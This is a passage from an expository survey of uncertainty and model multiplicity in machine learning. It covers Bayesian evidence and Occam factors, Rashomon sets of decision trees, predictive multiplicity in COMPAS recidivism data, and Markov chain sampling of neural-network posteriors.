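For numerical predictions, *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula that explicitly includes the size of the class. The model is a weighted sum of k known functions of the input, called regressors, plus noise of variance σ². Each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance σ0². The regressors are uncorrelated, and the average square of each is 1.

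Precision, the inverse of variance, adds up in this model. The prior contributes 1/σ0² to the precision of each coefficient, and n examples contribute n/σ². The posterior variance of a coefficient is the inverse of the total. All k coefficients add their variances to the prediction, so on average over inputs

epistemic variance ≈ k / (1/σ0² + n/σ²).

With σ0 = σ = 1 and n = 99, the variance is 0.03 for three regressors and 0.30 for 30. The corresponding mutual information is about 0.02 and 0.19 bits. The formula assumes that n is much larger than k. Otherwise, chance correlations in the sample leave some combinations of coefficients poorly determined, and the true variance is higher than the formula gives.

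The rise from 0.03 to 0.30 also depends on the prior. If every coefficient has a prior variance of 1, the model with 30 regressors has a total prior variance of 30, ten times that of the smaller model. Giving each coefficient a variance of 1/k instead fixes the total at 1. The formula then becomes k/(k + 99), which is about 0.029 for three regressors and 0.23 for 30, and stays below 1 for any k. A prior can also favour the first regressors over the later ones, for example with variances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The total prior variance is again at most 1, but here the later coefficients are almost certainly close to zero and add little uncertainty.

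| Prior variance of the coefficients | 3 regressors | 30 regressors | Limit for very many regressors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 each | 0.03 | 0.30 | none |
| 1/k each | 0.029 | 0.23 | 1 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... | 0.029 | 0.062 | 0.062 |

All three priors allow the same functions, since a Gaussian rules out no value of a coefficient.

Fellaji and colleagues hold that epistemic uncertainty should increase with the number of parameters, although their experiments with neural networks mostly show the opposite. Their principle compares a model with a submodel that freezes some parameters and keeps the same prior on the others. The first row of the table shows this comparison. Uncertainty also rises in the other two rows, but much less in the last.

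### More fitting models, less disagreement

In general, a larger set of fitting models need not mean more weighted uncertainty. Suppose that two equally weighted models fit the data, and that one predicts positive for a new input while the other predicts negative. The uncertainty is 1 bit. Now enlarge the class so that six more models fit, all of which predict positive. Under a uniform prior, the weights are now 7/8 to 1/8, and the uncertainty is

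−(7/8) log₂(7/8) − (1/8) log₂(1/8) ≈ 0.54 bits.

The version space has quadrupled and the input is still ambiguous, but disagreement has fallen by almost half. The probability that two random draws disagree has also fallen, from 50% to 22%.

This case even meets the definition of a submodel. Let parameter a take the values 1 and 2, and parameter b the values 1 to 4, with all eight combinations equally likely. If b = 1, the prediction is positive for a = 1 and negative for a = 2. For any other value of b, it is positive. Fixing b at 1 gives back the two original models with their original weights.

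Fellaji and colleagues do prove the weaker statement that knowing all the parameters gives at least as much information about the label as knowing some of them. As they note, this compares the full model with a weighted average over all its submodels. In practice, people usually want to compare the full model with one particular submodel.

The uncertainty also depends on the prior, as it did on the number line. If the original two models keep 99% of the weight between them, the uncertainty stays very close to 1 bit.

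### Weighing whole classes against each other

The denominator p(D), called the marginal likelihood or evidence, is the probability that a model drawn at random from the prior would produce the observed data. With noise-free labels, it is the fraction of the class's prior weight on models that fit the data. It doesn't affect comparisons between models within a class, but it can be used to compare one class with another.

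On the number line, this share is 30% for thresholds, 24% for one interval and 16% for two intervals. If the three classes start out equally plausible, their posterior probabilities are 43%, 34% and 23%. Averaging over all three classes gives the number 8 a 71% chance of being positive, with 0.86 bits of uncertainty. Thresholds alone would give no uncertainty, and either interval class alone would give 1 bit.

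MacKay (1992), in *Bayesian Interpolation*, splits the evidence into two factors. Take one parameter, with a prior spread evenly over a range of width Δ₀, and suppose that only values within a narrower range of width Δ fit well. The integral over the parameter is then approximately

evidence ≈ best-fit likelihood × Δ/Δ₀.

The ratio Δ/Δ₀ is called the Occam factor, after Occam's razor, the principle of not preferring a needlessly complex explanation. For the thresholds, it is 3/10. MacKay describes a model as a collection of equivalent submodels, only one of which remains after the data are taken into account. The Occam factor is one divided by the number of submodels in the collection.

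With several parameters, the factors roughly multiply. In the regression with 99 examples, the standard deviation of each coefficient shrinks from 1 to 0.1, so each coefficient reduces the probability that the class gives the data by a factor of about ten, relative to its best fit. Going from three regressors to 30 therefore adds a penalty of about 10²⁷, and the larger class does better only if the extra regressors improve the best fit by more than that factor. This penalty arises automatically because the probabilities that a class gives to all possible data sets must sum to 1, so a class that can produce many data sets gives most of them a low probability.

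*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the irregular orbit of Mercury. General relativity allowed only the orbit that astronomers saw, so its evidence was much higher than that of an undiscovered planet or a cloud of debris, either of which could have explained many different orbits.

A model with high evidence can still get little weight if its prior probability is low. MacKay cites the physicist E. T. Jaynes's "Sure Thing" hypothesis, which predicts exactly the data that occurred and so has enormous evidence. But it is one of an immense number of similar hypotheses, one for each possible data set, so each should have a correspondingly tiny prior probability.

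Lotfi and colleagues also argue that the evidence is a poor guide to how well a model will predict after training. In the regression example, increasing the prior standard deviation of each of the three coefficients from 1 to 10 reduces the evidence by a factor of about 1,000, but raises the epistemic variance only from 0.0300 to 0.0303, because the data dominate both posteriors. The evidence is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each data point given the earlier ones. A vague prior leads the model to assign low probabilities to the first few points, which reduces the whole product even if all the later predictions are excellent.

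In their experiments with neural networks, the marginal likelihood was sometimes negatively correlated with performance on new data. As a partial remedy, they left out the first terms of the product. The resulting "conditional" marginal likelihood tracked performance better. Averaging over several classes can therefore make the final answer depend on details of the priors that hardly matter within any one class.

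### Priors that suit a large class

In *Occam's Razor*, Rasmussen and Ghahramani (2000) tested how the evidence changes with model size under two priors. They generated 24 noisy points from a step function and fitted sums of sine and cosine waves, from order 0 (a constant) to order 11. When all frequencies had the same prior variance, the evidence peaked at about order 6. That model confidently predicted a dip in a gap between the data points, but the true function has no dip there.

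They then made the prior variance of each wave fall with the cube of its frequency. The evidence no longer favoured a particular size. Above a certain order it stayed flat, and the predictions and their error bars hardly changed. The error bars in the gap also became more reasonable with this prior. Adding high-frequency waves enlarged the class, but the prior gave them so little weight that the uncertainty stayed about the same, as in the last row of the regression table.

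Occam's razor still applied, but to the complexity of functions rather than the number of parameters. When Rasmussen and Ghahramani fixed the order at 200 and varied how fast the prior variance falls with frequency, the evidence peaked near the cubic rate. Slower rates make rough functions too likely under the prior, and faster rates make them too unlikely. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) makes the related point that how prediction error changes as models grow depends on the prior given to each model size.

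### Very wide networks

Neural networks have a similar limit. In a network with one hidden layer of H units, the output is the sum of the units' activations multiplied by output weights. If all weights are random and independent, the output at any input is a sum of H independent terms. Neal used the central limit theorem in 1996 to show that the distribution of this sum approaches a Gaussian as H grows. *Posterior Inference on Shallow Infinitely Wide Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) gives his conditions as bounded activations and output weights with variance c/H for some constant c. Dividing by H keeps the total variance fixed, as 1/k did in the regression.

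The outputs at several inputs are then also jointly Gaussian. A distribution over functions with this property is called a Gaussian process, and it is completely described by a covariance function, which gives how strongly the outputs at any two inputs vary together. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017) and *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018) extended Neal's result to networks with many layers.

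In this limit, linear algebra gives the exact posterior for regression. Suppose the prior variance is 1 everywhere and the data consist of one noise-free observation. If the output at a new input has correlation ρ with the observed output, its remaining variance is 1 − ρ². At ρ = 0.9, this is 0.19. Far from the observed input, where the correlation is close to zero, it is still almost the prior variance of 1.

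Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks*, proved that the exact posterior of a finite network converges to that of the Gaussian process as all its layers become wide. With this kind of prior, the uncertainty for each input therefore settles at a definite level as the network widens. The theorem concerns the exact posterior, which practical methods for large networks only approximate.

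Widening a network changes both its prior and the set of functions it can represent. *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks* (2021) separates these effects by studying deep Gaussian processes, which feed the output of one Gaussian process into another. These can approximate any function at any width, so widening them changes only the prior. As the width increases, they approach ordinary Gaussian processes. In one example, a deep process of width 1 fitted a sudden step in the data, but the infinite-width limit could not. Extra width can therefore make a useful function less likely under the prior, even though the model can still approximate it.

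### The case for a flexible class

In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, Wilson and Izmailov (2020) argue for choosing a large model class, although many people choose a small one for fear of overfitting. Their example is whether to fit monthly numbers of airline passengers with a straight line, a cubic or a polynomial of degree 10,000. Most audiences choose one of the first two. Wilson and Izmailov choose the third because nobody believes that a line or a cubic generated the data, and the large polynomial includes both as special cases.

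Their argument depends on separating two properties of a model. Its support is the range of data sets it could produce at all, and its inductive biases are the relative probabilities it gives them. VC dimension roughly measures support. In their view, support should be as wide as possible, and the prior should favour the kinds of functions that are plausible for the problem.

They tested this view with a Gaussian process on CIFAR-10, the set of photographs that Zhang and colleagues had used with random labels. Trained on random labels, it fitted every training image but scored 10.4% on the test images, about the level of guessing. Trained on the true labels, it scored 54.3%. A model can be flexible enough to fit pure noise and still learn a real pattern. The marginal likelihood also fell as the share of random labels increased, so the prior gave more weight to the real pattern than to noise.

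Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls such a preference a "soft inductive bias". His main example is a high-degree polynomial with a penalty that increases with the degree of each term. If the data lie on a line, many settings of the coefficients fit them perfectly, but the line has the lowest penalty. In simulations with different amounts of data, a 15th-degree polynomial with this penalty did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalized 15th-degree polynomial. Wilson also discusses a well-known textbook example in which the evidence favours polynomials of intermediate degree. He attributes this to a prior that gives every coefficient the same variance, as in Rasmussen and Ghahramani's first experiment.

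A theorem supports part of this argument. Suppose that the models form a countable list, and that each has a prior weight P(h), chosen before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model's error rate is at most

training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

In this bound, the margin above a model's training error depends on the model's own prior weight, rather than on the size of the whole class as in the previous section's finite-class bound. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a model with a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ has an error rate at most 8 percentage points above its training error, however many other models the class contains. For a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, the margin is 26 points. If the prior gives more weight to models that a computer can store in fewer bits, the bound is tighter for compressible networks. Wilson cites a result of this type that limits the error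 of a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10 to 16.6%.

Haussler and colleagues found a similar result in 1991 for classes of infinite VC dimension. They divided such a class into parts of finite dimension and averaged the parts' dimensions, weighted by prior probability, to get an effective dimension. If a part with dimension 3 has 99% of the prior probability and a part with dimension 1,000 has 1%, the effective dimension is about 13.

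There is also some evidence that data determine only a small part of a large network. Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, estimate a model's effective dimension from how its test loss falls as the training set grows. For a network with 298,542 weights trained on CIFAR-10, they found an effective dimension of about 5,800, or 1.9% of the number of weights. If the data determined every weight, this measure would equal half the number of weights. The estimate comes from ordinary training runs, so it reflects the training method as well as the prior.

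### Objections about priors and wrong models

The bound holds for any prior chosen in advance, including one that favours complicated models, which would then get the tighter guarantees. It therefore doesn't show that simple models are more likely to be right, and it doesn't fully answer the objection by Sterkenburg and colleagues that no theorem connects an individual model's simplicity with low error. Wilson addresses this with the empirical claim that real data sets tend to have short descriptions and that neural networks tend to find them.

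A flexible class also makes the prior harder to choose. With the uniform prior over all labellings in the previous section, the training data left a full bit of uncertainty about the label of each unseen input. Wilson and Izmailov agree that wide support is useless if the prior spreads too evenly over it. In practice, researchers usually put a simple Gaussian prior on a network's weights and rely on the architecture to produce a sensible prior over functions. In an exchange with MacKay published as *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), the statistician Andrew Gelman said he almost always wanted a bigger model than the one he was using, but the crudeness of his models usually stopped him. As he put it, "Bigger models need bigger prior distributions".

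The other objection concerns the assumption that one model in the class is right. Suppose that a coin is fair, but the class contains only two models, with a probability of heads of 0.9 and 0.2. With equal weights, the average prediction is 0.55, which is close to the truth. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the odds in favour of the second model are

(0.2 × 0.8)⁵⁰ / (0.9 × 0.1)⁵⁰ ≈ 3 trillion to one.

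The prediction is now 0.2, which is worse than it was with less data, yet the epistemic uncertainty has practically vanished. Wilson acknowledges this risk in a 2019 article, citing Thomas Minka. A Bayesian model average assumes that one of the models is correct, so it can get worse with more data if the truth is a combination of them.

Wilson and Izmailov cite the danger of a wrong model as a reason to use large classes. If the class also includes a fair coin, even with a prior weight of 1%, the same 100 tosses favour it by about 100 million to one. But this works only if the larger class contains the truth or something close to it, and a narrow posterior doesn't show whether it does.

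Tempering can reduce the damage by raising the likelihood to a power below 1, so that the data count for less. Wilson and Izmailov list "Safe Bayes" among the names for this approach. With a power of 1/10, the odds in the two-model example fall to 18:1 and the prediction is 0.24. Further tosses would still push the prediction towards 0.2.

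## Complete lists of good models, and what they show about individual decisions

Counting arguments and Bayesian theory describe the good models in a class without producing them. For some small classes, a computer can now list all of them. Anyone with such a list can count the good models and see which people's predictions depend on the choice of model.

### How to list every good decision tree

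A decision tree makes predictions using yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person is under 21 or has more than three prior offences. Each answer leads either to another question or to a leaf, which contains a prediction. If there are ten possible questions and each prediction uses at most four, there are more than 9 × 10²⁰ possible trees, too many to test one by one. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presented the first method that finds all the good ones. Its algorithm, TreeFARMS, proves that large groups of trees contain no good tree and skips them.

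It scores each tree by

objective = error rate on the training data + λ × number of leaves.

The penalty λ favours small trees. With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it corrects more than 1% of the predictions. The Rashomon set contains every tree whose objective is at most (1 + ε) times the lowest objective, so the tolerance is proportional to that minimum.

The search works as follows:

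1. An older algorithm, GOSDT, finds the best objective in the class. If this is 0.30 and ε is 10%, the threshold is 0.33.
2. TreeFARMS builds trees from the top down. In an unfinished tree, some leaves are final and others may still split. Even if further splits removed every error in the open leaves, the objective could not fall below the errors in the final leaves plus the penalty for the leaves so far. If the final leaves misclassify 31% of all examples and the tree has three leaves, the minimum is 0.31 + 0.03 = 0.34. This is above the threshold, so the algorithm discards the tree and every tree that could grow from it.
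3. A tighter bound uses examples that have the same answers to all questions but different labels. No tree can tell them apart, so it must get at least the smaller group wrong. Suppose the final leaves misclassify only 28% of examples, which gives a minimum of 0.31. If unavoidable errors in the open leaves amount to another 2.5%, the minimum rises to 0.335 and the tree can go.
4. The algorithm joins the surviving subtrees. Any subtree for the people who answer "yes" can go with any subtree for those who answer "no", as long as their objectives add up to no more than the threshold.

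To save memory, TreeFARMS groups subtrees that cover the same examples and have the same objective. Xin and colleagues illustrate this with ten training examples and a threshold of 0.40. The first question has five possible subtrees on its left, with objectives of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and three on its right, with objectives of 0.20 and 0.10. These subtrees can form 15 trees, but the algorithm checks only six sums. Only 0.30 + 0.20 exceeds the threshold, which rules out one tree. On real data the saving is much larger, because the objective can take only about as many values as there are training examples, while the number of good trees is often many times higher.

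### What the lists contain

The COMPAS data set, which the news organisation ProPublica published in 2016, contains criminal records and shows who was arrested again within two years of release. The credit company FICO released a data set on loan defaults. Monk2 is a small artificial benchmark. The table gives results for λ = 0.01 and a tolerance of 10%, or 15% for the votes. The totals for the first three rows are the reported trees per second multiplied by the running time.

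| Data set | Examples | Yes-or-no features | Good trees | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,907 | 12 | about 265,000 | 3 seconds |
| FICO | 10,459 | 17 | about 81,000 | 64 minutes |
| Monk2 | 169 | 11 | about 106 million | 46 seconds |
| Votes in the US Congress | 435 | 32 | 1 | 17 seconds |

These counts depend heavily on the settings. With a leaf penalty of 0.005 and a tolerance of 15%, the COMPAS list grows to about 10¹² trees. The counts also overstate the number of different rules, because two trees can apply the same tests in a different order and make the same prediction for everyone.

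Xin and colleagues gave other methods the same amount of time to find good trees. On COMPAS, a random forest, which trains many trees on random parts of the data, found about 200 of the 265,000 good trees. A program that samples trees from a Bayesian posterior found fewer than one on average. On Monk2, the sampling program produced 488 different trees, but hardly any were good enough for the list. The researchers point out that without the complete list, they could not have known how few of the good trees these methods find.

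The list also covers some uncertainty about the data. Xin and colleagues prove that if someone removes a share s of the examples, the best tree for the remaining ones is still in the original Rashomon set, provided that

ε ≥ 2s / (best objective).

If the best objective is 0.35, a tolerance of 5.7% is enough for s = 1%. A list with a tolerance of 10% therefore contains the tree that would have been best if 1% of the people had been missing from the records, whichever people they were.

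### A long list can be a tiny share of the class

COMPAS has 12 features, so it allows more trees than the 9 × 10²⁰ possible with ten features and four questions. The 265,000 good ones are therefore fewer than three in every 10¹⁶ trees in the class. By comparison, 30% of all thresholds on the number line fitted the data.

The share of good trees tends to fall as trees get deeper because the number of bad trees grows faster than the number of good ones. Suppose there are ten possible yes-or-no questions, four of them informative, and a tree is good only if all its questions are informative. Four of the ten one-question trees are then good, or 40%. A two-level tree follows each answer to the first question with a different question, so there are 10 × 9 × 9 = 810 possible trees, of which 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 are good, or 4.4%. Adding the second level multiplies the number of good trees by 9 and the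 total number of trees by 81.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* proves a version of this result for decision trees and reports the same pattern in 19 data sets. This matches what Semenova and colleagues found in 52 data sets, where the Rashomon ratio eventually fell. When a richer class still reduces the training error, the ratio need not fall, because some of the added models fit the training data better than any in the smaller class.

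The same work explains why large Rashomon ratios are common in fields such as criminal justice and lending, where outcomes are hard to predict. Noise makes measured error rates less reliable. If one label in five is flipped at random, a model that misclassifies 5% of examples with clean labels will appear to misclassify 23%, and the standard error on 200 examples doubles from 1.5 to 3 percentage points. Because chance fluctuations are this large, a rich class contains many models that match the training labels by luck. Analysts notice that these models fail on held-out data, so they choose shallower trees or fewer variables, and the simpler class has a larger Rashomon ratio. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that analysts with noisy labels would have to simplify even if the process behind the data were complex.

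For ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on the squared weights, noise has this effect without any decision by an analyst. Adding independent noise of variance s² to every input raises the average squared error of a model with weights w by

s² (w₁² + w₂² + ...).

This is exactly a ridge penalty. Penalizing large weights has the same effect as using a simpler model class, and *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* proves that the Rashomon ratio rises.

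### Why good models drop out

In the number-line example, a richer class removed thresholds from the Rashomon set by lowering the best error rate. A percentage tolerance strengthens this effect because the permitted gap shrinks along with the best loss. Suppose the best tree has a loss of 0.20, so a 5% tolerance admits trees with losses up to 0.21. If the class also includes neural networks and the best of these has a loss of 0.10, the cutoff falls to 0.105 and no tree qualifies. The permitted gap halves from 0.010 to 0.005.

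In *CASHomon Sets*, Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They searched six kinds of model at once, including decision trees, boosted trees, neural networks and linear models. "CASH" stands for combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimization, or choosing the kind of model and its training settings together. They drew 8,000 settings for each learning algorithm and kept those whose loss was within 5% of the lowest overall. They measured loss with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1.

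Training a model for every setting takes a lot of computation, so the algorithm trains models for only some settings and uses a Gaussian process to predict the loss for the rest. It repeatedly picks the setting whose result would most reduce uncertainty about which settings have a loss below the cutoff and about the cutoff itself, which depends on the best loss and so isn't known in advance. The resulting set contains only models that ordinary training can produce, whereas TreeFARMS also finds good trees that no standard training method would return.

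Ewald and colleagues tested GOSDT's optimal sparse trees on five data sets. On four of them, no such tree was within 5% of the best model. On the fifth, COMPAS, the final set included every kind of model. On Monk2, a neural network classified everything correctly with full confidence, which gave it a Brier score of 0, so only models that also scored 0 qualified. The TreeFARMS set for Monk2 included trees that predicted worse than a constant probability would.

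On the FICO credit data, boosted trees performed best, but logistic regression, ordinary decision trees, neural networks and support vector machines also qualified. A lender could therefore choose among very different kinds of model with almost no loss of accuracy.

*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) measures the tolerance from a fixed reference model. If the reference stays the same as the class grows, the threshold doesn't move, so the set of good models can only grow. But the set may then include models that are clearly worse than the best available one, and their disagreement would be a poor guide to what remains uncertain.

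### Different reasons for the same prediction

Models from different classes can also make the same prediction but have different explanations for it. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four kinds of tree-based model and a logistic regression on 24 public data sets. The models' average accuracies ranged from 79% to 83%, and all five made the same prediction for 68% of the test cases.

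The study then looked only at cases on which all five agreed. It used SHAP, a standard method for dividing a prediction among the input features, and compared the resulting feature rankings between pairs of models. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. In the COMPAS data, prior convictions ranked as the main reason for a high-risk prediction from XGBoost, a boosted-tree model, while age ranked first for logistic regression.

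Thackshanaramana concludes that the hypothesis class drives the disagreement. One reason is that a linear model gives each feature a contribution that doesn't depend on the other features, while trees can combine them. The central experiment is weaker evidence for this than it looks. XGBoost models with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, compared with 0.37 between XGBoost and logistic regression, but XGBoost makes hardly any random choices under its default settings, so the models with different seeds were probably identical. Neural networks from a single class had an average correlation of only 0.55, close to the 0.51 to 0.53 between different classes.

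Models that agree on a yes-or-no label can also have different scores. One may estimate a risk of 55% and another 90%, and both predict "yes". SHAP explains the score, so some of the disagreement about reasons may come from these differences in scores.

### When many good models widen a prediction interval

For numerical predictions, the good models may differ without making a forecast noticeably less certain. In *When Does Model Multiplicity Affect Prediction Intervals?*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found a sharp transition in ridge regression between a range where multiplicity has no visible effect on the intervals and one where it does. All six standard data sets they tested fell in the first range at the usual tolerances.

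A simplified calculation shows how a sharp transition can arise. Take a linear model with k uncorrelated inputs, each with an average square of 1, and noise of standard deviation σ. Moving the weights a distance r from the best ones raises the average squared error by r². If the tolerance is a fraction τ of the noise variance, the good models fill a ball of radius σ√τ around the best one. A typical input has a length of √k, so their predictions for it range over

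best prediction ± σ√(τk).

With ten inputs and a tolerance of 1%, the good models' predictions span ±0.32σ. Noise alone means that an interval containing 95% of outcomes has to extend to ±1.96σ, so it already includes all of these predictions. Including them requires a wider interval only when τk exceeds 1.96², or about 3.84, which at a tolerance of 1% takes more than 384 inputs. A richer class brings the problem closer to this threshold, but may have no effect on the interval until it reaches it.

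Small differences between good models can reverse a yes-or-no decision. If a court treats everyone with an estimated risk above 50% as high-risk, someone whose estimates range from 48% to 53% across good models will be high-risk according to some of them and not others.

### Whose prediction depends on the choice of model

Predictive multiplicity occurs when models of nearly equal accuracy make conflicting predictions for the same person. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) introduced two measures of it in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*. Both compare a baseline model, usually the most accurate one, with all other models in the class whose error rate is at most ε higher.

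- Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one competing model contradicts the baseline.
- Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if a single competing model replaced the baseline.

Ambiguity is at least as large as discrepancy, because different people's predictions may change under different models. In the paper's example, 100 people answer two yes-or-no questions, with 25 people for each combination of answers. The true label is positive if exactly one answer is "yes". No linear rule can express this, and four linear rules tie for best, each wrong about one combination. Any two of these rules disagree on 50 people, so discrepancy is 50%. Whichever rule is chosen, everyone would get a different prediction from at least one of the other three, so ambiguity is 100%.

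A richer class can also reduce ambiguity. If the rules in this example can also use the product of the two answers as an input, some of them classify all 100 people correctly. With a tolerance of 1%, only these rules remain in the Rashomon set, and they all classify each person the same way. Ambiguity falls from 100% to 0, although the class still contains the four old rules.

Marx and colleagues compute ambiguity without listing every model. For each person, an optimization program searches for the most accurate linear model that gives that person the opposite prediction. If that model's error is within the tolerance, the person counts as ambiguous. To compute discrepancy, the program searches for the model within the tolerance that disagrees with the baseline on the most people.

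They applied this method to eight data sets on rearrest and failure to appear in court, with a tolerance of one percentage point. On the COMPAS data for rearrest, the best linear model had a training error of 32.7%. Ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy 17%. Across all eight data sets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%.

They also trained 1,100 logistic regressions with different penalties, a simpler method that many analysts could use. This gave an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7% on the same COMPAS data. A collection of trained models can show that multiplicity exists but may miss most of it.

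Hard problems leave more room for disagreement. Wherever two models give opposite answers, one of them is wrong, so discrepancy cannot exceed the sum of their error rates, which is at most

2 × (baseline error) + ε.

For COMPAS this limit is 66%, far above the measured 17%. For a model with an error of 2%, it would be only 5%.

Ambiguity is higher for some groups than for others. In the COMPAS data on violent rearrest, it was 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for Caucasians. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) examined risk scores instead of yes-or-no predictions and found a different pattern for rearrest, with ambiguity of 98% for Hispanics, 49% for Caucasians and 39% for African Americans. It also found that the results depend considerably on which performance measure defines the competing models.

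Yes-or-no measures can exaggerate a conflict, as *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) points out. A person whose score varies from 0.49 to 0.51 is as ambiguous as one whose score varies from 0.1 to 0.9. Hsu and Calmon's *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) therefore measures the spread of the scores for each person. In bits, it is

capacity = max over weights of [H(average prediction) − average of H(each model's prediction)].

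The expression in brackets is the mutual information measure from the first section. A Bayesian would use posterior weights, but capacity uses whichever weights make the disagreement largest. Suppose that 99 good models give a person a risk of 0.9 and one gives 0.1. With equal weights on the 100 models, the disagreement is 0.025 bits. The capacity is 0.531 bits, reached by putting half the weight on the model that gives 0.1 and half on the other 99. The original paper reports 2 to the power of the capacity. This value ranges from 1, for full agreement, to the number of possible labels.

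Hsu and Calmon show that a few models, at most one for each possible label, are always enough to determine the capacity. For a yes-or-no prediction, the models with the highest and lowest scores are enough. Adding models to a Rashomon set therefore cannot reduce anyone's capacity unless the threshold moves and other models drop out.

Ewald and colleagues compared the capacity of TreeFARMS's lists with that of their own sets, which mix several model classes, averaged over a whole data set. In most cases the tree lists had more disagreement but worse predictions. On COMPAS, the mixed set had both better predictions and more disagreement. The moving threshold may explain this. Where other kinds of model were much more accurate than trees, the cutoff became stricter and removed many conflicting models. On COMPAS the other models were only slightly better, so the trees stayed and the new models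 added to the disagreement. But TreeFARMS lists every good tree, while the mixed sets only sample trained models, so model class may not explain the whole difference.

These figures come from models that Marx, Xin, Ewald, Thackshanaramana and their colleagues trained on public records, not from deployed systems. The COMPAS records are from real defendants, but Marx and colleagues balanced the data so that half the cases were positive. An ambiguity of 44% means that the available data and the choice of a linear model don't determine 44% of the predictions, but a court using another model wouldn't necessarily have decided 44% of cases differently, because decisions also depend on how judges use the scores.

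### Arbitrary decisions or freedom to choose

Many researchers see multiplicity as a source of arbitrary decisions. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) give the example of a loan applicant whom one model rejects but another, equally accurate model would approve. The applicant then has reason to question the decision, and the paper describes this problem with a phrase quoted from earlier work, "crisis of justifiability". Accuracy justifies using one of the good models, but not the choice of the particular one that rejected this applicant.

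*Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) places this concern in a long tradition of research on uncertainty. It describes the focus on models that pass the selection criteria, and are therefore likely to be used, as new. According to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), decisions can also depend arbitrarily on the choice of training data or on the learning procedure, including its random seed.

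Marx and colleagues want developers to report ambiguity and discrepancy just as they report test error. An institution could then give people with conflicting predictions the more favourable one, or decide not to use a model at all. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) applies this idea to the European Union's AI Act. It recommends that providers of high-risk systems search for other models of comparable accuracy and report conflicting predictions to the organisations that use the systems.

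Other researchers see an opportunity when thousands of models are equally accurate, because an institution can then choose one that is simple enough to check by hand, or one that treats groups more equally, with little or no loss of accuracy. Xin and colleagues present TreeFARMS as a way to give users this choice, since an ordinary algorithm returns only one model. Semenova and colleagues argue that a large Rashomon ratio makes it likely that a simpler model exists, which gives an analyst reason to search for one. The recidivism study from 2026 lists finding less discriminatory models and resolving arbitrary decisions as the two main reasons for exploring Rashomon sets.

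Haghighat and colleagues try to reduce the disagreement among good models. One of their methods looks for pairs of models that disagree in the region around a person's data and corrects the predictions to make them less biased. Another uses a validation set to find and correct such local biases. They can then train a single interpretable model to reproduce the corrected predictions. In their experiments, disagreement fell while accuracy remained competitive. These corrections need enough similar cases to show which model is wrong, and without them several answers may remain equally defensible.

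A secondary goal such as fairness may not single out one model either. Marx and colleagues took the COMPAS models within one percentage point of the best accuracy and looked for those with the smallest difference in accuracy between African Americans and other groups. They found 102 models within 1% of that minimum difference.

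## Sampling experiments: the posterior of a neural network

A program can list every good tree in a class of small decision trees because the class is finite, but it can't list every well-fitting setting of a neural network's weights, which vary continuously. Researchers instead sample from the network's posterior or approximate it with a simpler distribution. In practice, both approaches miss some of the models that fit, which affects how much disagreement researchers measure between models.

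### Why the exact posterior is out of reach

Computing the numerator of Bayes' theorem for a single setting of the weights takes one pass through the training data. The denominator, the marginal likelihood, is an average over all possible settings. Trying only ten values of each weight would take 10¹⁰⁰ passes for a network with 100 weights, and modern image classifiers have millions. Jospin, Laga and colleagues (2020) write in *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* that standard methods of integration also fail because the posterior has a highly irregular shape. They group the alternatives into Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws samples, and variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution.

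### Sampling with Markov chains

Comparing two settings doesn't require the denominator. If the numerator is 6 for one setting and 2 for another, the first is three times as probable. Metropolis-Hastings methods need only such ratios, as *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) explains. They build a Markov chain, a sequence in which each setting depends only on the one before. In the simplest version, the program proposes a small random change to the weights. It always accepts a more probable setting, and it accepts one that is a third as probable with probability 1/3. In a long enough run, the chain visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability, and the average prediction of the visited networks approaches the Bayesian model average.

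A large random change to thousands of weights nearly always makes the fit worse, so this chain has to move in tiny steps. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which Radford Neal applied to neural networks in the 1990s, uses the slope of the posterior to travel further:

1. Treat the weights as the position of a particle on a landscape in which more probable settings lie lower.
2. Give the particle a push in a random direction.
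3. Simulate its motion in many small steps, and compute the slope on the full training set at each step.
4. Accept the end point or return to the start, with a probability that corrects for the errors of the simulation.

Because the particle moves without friction, it can travel far and still end at a plausible setting. HMC is exact for an infinitely long run, but a finite run may miss an entire region of good networks, and no diagnostic can rule this out.

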